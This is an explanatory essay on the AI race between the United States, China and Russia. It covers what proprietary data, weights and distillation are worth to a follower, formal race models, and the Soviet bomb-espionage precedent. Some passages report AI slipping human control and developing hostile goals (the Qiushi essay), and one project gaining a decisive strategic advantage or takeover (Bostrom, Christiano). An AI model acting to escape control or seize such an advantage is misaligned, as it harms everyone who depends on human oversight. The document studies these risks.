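# The race between the United States, China and Russia to advanced AI, and what proprietary data changes

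## The race, its contestants and what counts as proprietary data

The AI race is a competition between a few companies, and the governments that back them, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. American companies lead it, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind, and Russian ones are much further back. An Associated Press report, carried by the South African newspaper Sowetan in September 2026, named four leading Chinese developers: the start-ups Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and the technology giant Alibaba. Positions shift quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third in one world ranking in July 2026, shortly after its release, but had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models.

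The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time. Several companies have announced a goal beyond it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions of AGI vary, and a developer could meet a loose one well before a strict one, so any dispute over who reached AGI first may be about the definition. Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, would be a further step.

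A leader's advantage consists partly of machines and money and partly of information, which crosses borders more easily. How useful a piece of information is to a rival depends on the stage of model development it applies to.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Numbers inside the function, called weights, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. Developers use computing power, or compute, to train, test and run models.

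In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers trillions of tokens of web pages, books, computer code and other text, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The error at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Software then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average error. By a common estimate, training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For a hundred billion weights and ten trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The largest training runs require far more operations.

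The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of example requests with good answers, which people write or another model generates. Raters may also compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Fine-tuning takes comparatively little compute, but it needs experts' time, which is scarce.

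Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. If a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works especially well on models that write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, graders and often whole simulated workplaces for the model to practise in. It also needs a lot of compute, because chips have to generate every attempt, including the failed ones.

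In deployment, the developer runs the finished model for customers. Each token takes roughly 2*N* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model. This is tiny next to training, but the computation continues for as long as customers use the model. The developer also collects logs of what users asked and where the model failed, and may use them in the next round of training as far as its privacy terms allow.

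### The assets a rival might want

Proprietary data is information that a company keeps to itself and that helps to build AI. It includes datasets, user logs, training tasks and the model outputs that companies sell under restrictive terms. Weights and program code are not data in the everyday sense, but they belong in the same category because a rival state would also want them to help build AI. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo to the American president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an advocacy group, lists source code, training data, algorithms and weights among the things to protect.

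Much pretraining text is free on the open web, though collecting it takes effort. Developers license more from publishers, and a government can add to the supply by opening its own files. Companies rarely sell their user logs, because the logs contain customers' private business and lose much of their value once a competitor has them too. A rival can build up its own logs by attracting users, but it would have to steal those of a particular American company unless the company chose to share them. The Special Competitive Studies Project gave China the overall advantage in data, citing its vast population and looser rules. That argument applies better to consumer records than to data for the later stages of training, because a large population does not by itself produce worked answers to hard professional problems.

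Those answers, and the training tasks that go with them, come largely from contractors who recruit programmers, doctors or mathematicians and sell the work they produce. A rival with money can therefore buy similar material. It cannot copy the material by studying a chatbot's answers, because they don't show which exercises taught the chatbot a skill. A rival can get the exact collection that a leading company has built up, along with the matching graders, only from the company or its contractors, or through theft.

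Anyone with an account can buy model outputs. The seller's terms usually forbid customers to train competing models on them, but a developer can ignore the terms, send in millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it is the only way to acquire a closed model's abilities without inside access. Reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation, so companies have a reason to show users a summary instead of the full trace. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. Beijing rejects the accusation and calls the technique common in the industry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press, in a report published in Sowetan, that Washington had focused on AI's inputs, especially chips, and was only now finding that outputs might also be "a form of technology transfer".

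A model's weights file contains the whole model. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download this file, and most of China's leading models are open-weight, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). Most of the top American models are closed, so a rival can get their weights only with the owner's consent or by stealing them, perhaps with an insider's help. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model at its full capability without repeating any of the training. But a stolen copy does not include the developer's later improvements or a record of how the developer built the model.

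The last kind of asset is code and algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same compute, such as a better network design or a recipe for mixing training text. Some of these methods are in program files and some are only in people's heads. Companies seldom sell them, but a rival can hire the people who know them, wait for a published paper, or find them independently. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Brookings credits Chinese laboratories with real innovations that American AI leaders recognise, and singles out the sparse attention mechanism in DeepSeek's V3.2, which saves compute by letting the model consult only part of the preceding text. Stealing code saves a rival the time needed to rediscover a method, which may be years or very little.

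None of these assets is a chip, so export controls affect them all indirectly, by limiting what a rival can do with them. These controls are American rules that limit which chips and chip-making tools may reach China and Russia.

### Overtaking, copying and arriving together

For a follower, catching up means reaching the level the leader has now or had earlier, while leapfrogging means passing the leader to become the most capable developer. People often confuse the two, and loose talk of "the gap" adds to the confusion. Suppose the leader reaches some level in January and the follower reaches it in July. The backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now, is six months. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current level. If the follower needs until the next April to match the leader's July level, that gap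 is nine months. Researchers date such levels using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The value of proprietary data, or any other asset, to a follower depends on how much time and compute it saves and whether the follower has the means to use the saving. Sowetan quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that "the Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us". He is partly right, because a perfect copy of today's leading model is only as good as that model. But a developer that catches up by copying can put what it saves into its own research, and Bessent's remark doesn't rule out that research going well.

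It is unclear whether several developers will reach general capabilities at about the same time. A difference of a few months would matter little if AGI changed the world over decades. It could be decisive if AI took over AI research and each generation of models sped up the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Adam Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), warned that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between the AI powers, including China, and their followers until middle powers such as India, Japan or the European Union could never close it. It is much less clear whether it would also widen the gap between the United States and China.

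### Companies with states behind them

Companies, not ministries, build the leading models in both countries. According to Segal, the American government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Most of the knowledge about what the models can do is also inside the companies. Their relations with the state are sometimes poor. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

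Chinese developers stand closer to the state, though observers disagree about how close. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, setting long-term strategy and steering private effort towards it. In DigiChina's forum of China specialists, *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management describes a looser arrangement, in which officials make approved choices cheaper rather than telling firms which models to build or which chips to adopt. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, and energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the government had finished the plan, because compatibility had become a practical condition for large public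 contracts.

Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the same forum that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in America, but are poor at turning them into products. The new plan gives companies more say over state-funded projects, which Murphy takes as an admission that the problem is getting worse.

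"A state rival" is therefore shorthand for firms with state backing. A government can help such firms with money, electricity, public data and espionage, but it depends on the firms' engineers to use what its spies obtain.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out its long-range AI goals in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). China was to keep pace with the world's advanced AI by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The planners acknowledged weaknesses in areas including core algorithms and high-end chips, and they counted massive data resources as part of China's "unique advantage". They also wrote of "leapfrog development", a stock phrase for skipping stages of growth that need not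 mean passing the United States. Companies were to make the technical choices, while the government planned, guided and regulated.

Eight years later, the State Council emphasized the use of AI. Its *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the policy known in English as "AI Plus", sets a headline target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The policy also calls for better training datasets, the lawful release of copyrighted material from publicly funded projects, and payment to data suppliers according to the value they contribute. It promises long-term state finance and support for open-source AI.

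China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy to 2030, builds AI Plus into national planning. Writing for the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He found the Chinese and American plans more alike than their reputations suggest. Both treat AI as central to strategic competition, push for speed, and favour open models despite the safety risks. They differ most over the role of the state, which in China is to organise domestic chips, a national computing network and a market for data.

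The United States set out its position in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. Its opening sentence puts the country in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan expects the winner, the country with the largest AI ecosystem, to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, according to a passage reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The plan aims to win through private innovation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports to allies, and tighter controls on chips. The administration also wants to stop adversaries "free-riding" on American innovation and investment, and this aim brings proprietary data into official policy.

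AGI does not appear in the White House's summary of the plan. According to an article in The Wire China, an American business magazine, the Trump administration is more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. The idea of a national sprint to AGI comes more from companies and advocates than from the administration. The Special Competitive Studies Project, for instance, called for several parallel AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

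Both governments have recently begun to talk about the dangers of AI as well. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also attacked unilateral export controls and asked that AI remain under human control at all times. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the essay as the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't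 call for a slowdown. A few days after it appeared, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither side gave much detail.

Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks before the warning, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But much official worry is about more familiar threats. When the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed AI's dangers in September, political rumours and "hostile forces" featured prominently.

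### Whether China is racing to AGI

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from autumn 2025, remains the fullest case that China is pursuing AGI. It relies on institutions as much as on slogans. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city promised pooled compute, open pretraining datasets and research into new paths to AGI. Anhui province held a national competition with subsidies for winners who settled there, and in April 2025 Shanghai launched its own AGI programme. That same month, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model had startled the industry, Xi told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. The paper treats wide adoption and frontier research as parts of a single project, in which adoption brings in money and political legitimacy while research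 secures control of the technology.

The institutions exist, but some of Jamestown's inferences are weakly supported. Jamestown itself calls Xi's speech only a "tacit" endorsement of AGI. It also treats the AI Plus targets as a commitment to applied AGI, but the State Council's targets are adoption rates for devices and agents, which China could reach with models well short of AGI.

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the opposing view, that the AGI race is a powerful but misleading story. According to Brookings, Chinese firms compete instead on efficiency, on adoption through free open models, and on physical products such as robots, cars and phones. They do so partly because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American competitors, and partly because government policy encourages it. Brookings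 allows two exceptions, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. These exceptions complicate the argument, because the two men run two of the four leading developers that the Associated Press named.

The official wording gives little support to either side. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer and co-editor of the DigiChina forum, notes that the Five-Year Plan encourages exploration of "pathways toward general-purpose AI" and that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She reads this as keeping the option open without betting the economy on it. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, also stresses breadth of use more than likeness to a human mind. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the same Chinese term appears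 in the 2017 plan, in a line on mathematical models quoted by the Jamestown Foundation. Whether or not the Five-Year Plan was first, a passing reference is weak evidence of a national sprint to AGI.

Adoption and AGI research also overlap more than participants in the debate assume. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese route to human-level intelligence through embodied systems, which are machines that sense and act in the physical world. Shanghai's programme classes embodied intelligence as a subfield of AGI. The people building a humanoid robot may therefore see it as a step towards general intelligence, even if an American analyst classifies it as manufacturing.

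It helps to consider the aims of China's policymakers, laboratories and investors separately, as the believer and the sceptic do in ChinaTalk's imaginary debate, *An anon asks the question*. Beijing's published plans put adoption first. Some laboratories look more ambitious, and increasingly so. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The laboratories' aims probably affect China's chances of taking the lead more than the planners' aims do, since the laboratories train the models. The planners' priorities matter mainly because they affect how much money and how many chips go to frontier training instead of to factories, phones and hospitals.

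## Formal models of overtaking and of close finishes

How much a follower spends on frontier training should depend partly on whether it can still win. Economists have studied this question since at least the early 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes most of the reward. In the AI race, too, a competitor that is behind has to decide whether it can expect to get ahead, although no patent stops the runner-up from selling its own model.

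### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make a rival give up. Its simplest model has two firms and one discovery, worth *V*. Research costs *c* per unit of time. A firm's chance of making the discovery per unit of time, μ, rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on research. Its expected profit per unit of time is μ*V* − *c*, which is negative early on and positive later. A firm alone in the race would expect to profit overall, but two firms that both stayed until the end would expect to lose money. Under these conditions, the firm that started first stays in and the other drops out at once, however short the head start.

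The proof works backwards. If both firms kept going, the one with more experience would be the first to reach the point where staying is profitable even against a rival that never leaves. It would then stay, so the other firm, still facing a loss, would have to leave. Both can foresee this, so the later firm never starts, even if its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's, because it could never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

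The result depends on the follower never overtaking the leader. Neither firm can work faster, so the one with less experience always has less. Fudenberg and colleagues then relax this assumption in two ways, and in both the follower may have reason to compete.

A model can allow overtaking by splitting the research into stages, so that a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. The less experienced firm may finish the first stage first by luck. Its chance of winning then jumps above its rival's, and the old leader may quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower drops out at the start, stays for a limited time, or stays unless the leader passes the first stage early. Later models of races between states use luck in a similar way. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft model of two states, knowledge grows partly by chance,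 so the state that knows less may catch up or overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents technological uncertainty with a single number. At zero, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and the higher the number, the less a lead helps.

The other way to allow overtaking is to delay information. The discovery takes a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's choice only after the period ends. A follower two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step per period. A follower one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, hoping that the leader takes only one.

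In one example, the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two steps cost 20. The leader is one step from the end and the follower is two steps from it. If the follower sprints, taking two steps at once, while the leader takes a single step, they tie and each wins half the time. In equilibrium, the leader takes a single step 40% of the time and the follower sprints 24% of the time, so they tie in roughly one race in ten. A larger prize makes such a chase more likely, but it has no effect on a follower who is two steps behind the leader.

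Shorter delays help the leader. If firms see each other's moves twice as often, the follower competes only when it is at most half a step behind, and as the delay approaches zero, ε-preemption returns. In this model, the follower needs secrecy for its own progress more than access to the leader's secrets, because a leader that watches its rival closely can speed up in time to stay ahead.

This result does not imply that China should drop out of the AI race. The follower gives up because both firms would lose money if both stayed in, but a state that values second place, or that treats AI as a matter of national security, may not see staying in as a loss. Fudenberg and colleagues also rule out binding commitments. They note that if firms could make them, the less experienced firm could commit to staying and the leader would leave instead. A government that promises finance for many years comes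 closer to such a commitment than a private company can. Chinese developers have stayed in the race while some months behind, which suggests that the conditions for ε-preemption don't hold.

### Why a leader may stay with an old technology

In the patent races, all firms work with the same technology. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, asked what happens when a new technology arrives. Their model has two countries, called Britain and America, with equal workforces that produce food and manufactured goods. A country's manufacturing productivity rises with its total past manufacturing output, though by less and less. Firms learn from others in their own country but not from firms abroad. In ordinary times this widens the leader's advantage.

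A new technology then arrives that is better for any given amount of experience, but beginners are less productive with it than British firms are with the old one, so no British firm gains by switching. American firms pay lower wages, so they can make a profit at lower productivity. If manufactured goods take 60% of the world's spending, British wages are one and a half times American wages, and the new technology is profitable in America once it gives more than two-thirds of Britain's productivity. America then learns quickly because the technology is young, while Britain has little left to learn about the old one, so America may eventually overtake Britain. Brezis and colleagues had in mind cases like the eighteenth-century Dutch, who were rich from shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the somewhat poorer English.

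Overtaking in the model requires four conditions: the wage gap must be large, the new technology must look poor to experienced producers, experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one, and the new one must end up much better. It is doubtful whether AI meets all four. Frontier training depends on chips and electricity at least as much as on wages. Experience with older methods has also carried over so far. Reinforcement learning, for example, usually starts from a pretrained model, so a developer that was good at pretraining did not have to start over. A shortage of chips might have the same effect as low wages in the model, by pushing Chinese developers towards methods that a company with plenty of chips has no reason to try, but this is not a result of the model.

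A follower that becomes very good at copying the leader's methods may be less likely to find the method that replaces them. If America could acquire all of Britain's experience with the old technology, productivity and wages would be equal in the two countries. Firms in neither would want the new technology at first, so America would have lost its reason to leapfrog. Governments could change this, since a subsidy can make firms adopt a technology before it is profitable, but the leader's government can offer one too.

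### What a close race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the winner may cause a disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability affects the outcome of the race more than reducing safety does. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

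Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would want to change its choice on its own. In the first case, every team knows every team's capability, and the best team leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it at most an *s* − Δ chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. Above that level the runner-up does better by undercutting the leader, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With no lead, the leader takes no precautions.

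Now suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. In a third version each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

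| Setting | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full enmity (*e* = 1), skill matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5), skill matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both settings, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they then choose their precautions for an average race. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take fewer precautions. When they know everyone's, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the race is close. Which of these two cases is more dangerous depends on the setting, as the second row shows. More enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal.

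Each team in the model chooses once and can never respond to the others, so it does not follow that secrecy makes a real race safer. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance over time until each decides to stop for good. Every advance by the more capable firm risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. If the news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news is not always better, though, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

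*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms can pause and restart, and the danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader may pause until the follower catches up, after which both advance at the speed of safety research. The follower catches up without copying anything, but it does not overtake. This restraint is harder to sustain the longer firms can keep new models internal, because a firm that breaks it builds a larger lead before its rival notices.

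These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing that a rival is strong can make a team reckless, but seeing that the rival has slowed down can allow the team to hold back. Mistaken beliefs are also risky. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's capability is fixed and the most capable team wins in equilibrium, so no team overtakes another and the model can't show whether stolen data would change the winner. It does suggest how a narrower lead would affect the leader. If both sides know that copying has halved the lead, the leader can be only half as cautious and still win. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom reached a related conclusion about voluntary sharing, that openness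 about source code and science could make the competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives.

### A short lead and a fast finish

Bostrom examined how much a short lead matters in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which KatjaGrace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. He asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. In the historical examples he considered, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence took decades, many projects would be going through it at once, but if it took a few weeks, the leader would finish before any other project had started.

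In intermediate cases, the projects' development periods overlap. But if progress accelerates, a project that started just after the leader could still be far behind it in ability when the leader finishes. The gap also depends on how quickly ideas spread and on whether being far ahead makes it easier to stay ahead.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the opposing view in the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them. He also argued that a small group with better technology does less research than everyone else combined, so the rest of the world overtakes it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that a small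 company could take over the world in secret, but it applies much less to a contest between the United States and China, since each already has a large share of the world's resources.

Larks, a reader of the post, asked why a rival that had the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another reader, DanielFilan, replied that the rival might need time to accept that its own approach was going to lose, and that the code might suit computing resources different from the rival's. A delay of a few months for these reasons would decide the outcome of a climb that took ten weeks, but would be unimportant in one that took ten years.

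The case for a decisive lead is weaker if AI improves slowly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that even gradual improvement could produce one. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* along with an improved version of the argument. There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research, so accelerating improvement is less speculative than it was in 2014, but how long it would last is still unknown.

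### A worked example

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on some scale of capability, or 1.25 a month, and the follower improves at the same rate, 7 months behind. The follower is then 8.75 points behind. These numbers are illustrative, though published measurements have been of a similar size.

At some threshold, the leader's AI becomes useful enough in research to double the leader's rate of progress, to 2.5 points a month. The follower reaches the threshold 7 months later, when the leader is 17.5 points past it. The backward-looking gap is still 7 months, but the gap in capability has doubled. With a tenfold speed-up, the capability gap would be 87.5 points. The forward-looking gap depends on the follower's rate after the threshold. If that rate also doubles, the follower needs 7 months to reach the leader's current level. If it stays the same, perhaps because the follower lacks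 the chips to use its better AI in research, the follower needs 14 months.

Two competitors that are close in time can therefore be far apart in capability. How much the gap matters depends on what the points mean in practice. A 17.5-point gap is small if it separates a good programmer from a slightly better one, but large if it separates the ability to defend a network from the ability to break into any network.

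At the original rates, if the follower copies everything the leader has, but only once, the gap falls from 8.75 points to zero. If the follower then gains only 10 points a year by its own efforts, it is 5 points behind after a year, and the old gap is back after 21 months. The table shows the results at other rates. The leader gains 15 points a year in every row except the last.

| Follower's own gain in a year | Position after a year without copying | Position after a year with one complete copy at the start |
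| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 13.75 behind | 5 behind |
| 15 points | 8.75 behind | level |
| 18 points | 5.75 behind | 3 ahead |
| 10 points, leader stops | 1.25 ahead | 10 ahead |

In general, let *G* be the gap at the start, *C* the part of it that copying closes, *L* the leader's yearly gain and *F* the follower's. After *t* years the gap is

*G* − *C* + (*L* − *F*)*t*.

The follower cannot copy what the leader doesn't have, so *C* is at most *G*, and the gap can turn negative only if *F* is greater than *L*. Copying alone can bring the follower level with the leader, but to overtake, the follower must then progress faster than the leader, either by speeding up or because the leader slows down or stops. Copying can still make overtaking happen much sooner. A follower that gains 18 points a year needs nearly three years to draw level without copying, but moves ahead at once with a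 complete copy.

The rule relies on some assumptions that real copying may violate. It treats capability as a single scale, on which a copy can at best equal the original. But a follower may have good methods of its own, and adding 2 points' worth of them to a complete copy would put it 2 points ahead on the first day. The example also assumes that copying is instant. If copying takes three months, the leader gains 3.75 points in the meantime, and the follower's copy is that far behind when it is finished.

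Most importantly, the example assumes that what the follower copies doesn't affect its rate of progress. A better model may help with research, and the money and chips saved by copying can go into experiments. But to pass a leader that gains 15 points a year, a follower that gains 10 would have to raise its rate by more than half. Stolen weights alone are unlikely to do that, because the leader has the same model and probably more chips to run it on. Stolen methods are similarly limited, because the leader already uses them.

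Copying may also go on for years instead of happening once. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower that advances through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. The follower overtakes only if its own research advances faster than the leader does, as with a single copy. If the leader advances faster, the gap settles at the difference between the two speeds divided by the share closed each month.

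If the follower in the worked example closes a tenth of the gap every month by copying and gains 10 points a year through its own research, the gap settles at about 4.2 points, or 3.3 months of the leader's progress. Without copying, the same follower would fall further behind every year. Steady copying can thus keep a weak follower in close second place permanently. If the leader's progress and the follower's own research both double in speed, the gap grows to 8.3 points but still equals 3.3 months of progress at the leader's new speed.

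Copying also slows as the follower approaches, because there is less left to copy. In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader could cut research from 50% to about 1% of its computing power and keep its lead.

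That conclusion depends on inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and did not measure. Small changes in them make a large difference. In the simpler version of his model, with constant speeds and a catch-up time of twelve months, an assumed lead of four months implies that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress and its own research 6%. With a lead of eight months, the shares are 58% and 42%. To find out whether a real follower could overtake, one would need evidence of how fast it improves when it has nothing to copy.

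## Historical cases of espionage, imitation and simultaneous invention

The Soviet atomic bomb, the Soviet copies of IBM's computers and East Germany's industrial espionage are unusually well-documented cases of a follower copying a leader. The copier did not end up ahead in any of them, though copying helped much more in some cases than in others.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. By then it had received years of reports from inside the American project. Its best-known source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) names another source, Oscar Seborer, who passed on design information between 1944 and 1946.

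Soviet physicists were already skilled enough to use intelligence reports on the bomb. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated around 1941 that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. The German invasion then stopped most of the work. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project, which still had only about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945.

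Fuchs told the Soviets that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a bomb. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so this was new to them. He also described in detail the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Under pressure to finish quickly, Khariton and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, copied that design. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues about the spies. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising lines of research at meetings and let the physicists investigate for themselves. The physicists repeated some American work this way, but they also checked it.

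Most of the effort in the Soviet bomb project went into things that spies could not supply. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority, and by 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. In August 1945 the Soviet Union still didn't know where it would get its uranium. Khariton had helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Kurchatov's original target date for the bomb was 1947. Trouble with plutonium production closed a reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

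Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov said one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs alone saved between one and two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years. These estimates can't be tested, and people on both sides had reputations to protect. But Flerov had reason to play down the spies' contribution and Dean had reason to play it up, so their agreement is some evidence that the estimates are right. If espionage saved between six months and two years, it shortened the Soviet lag by between a tenth and a third.

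Stolen AI weights could save more time than this, at least at first, because they are the finished model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build the bomb from the description Fuchs supplied. But the benefit could fade sooner, because a four-year-old AI model is of little use against current ones, while a bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city in 1949.

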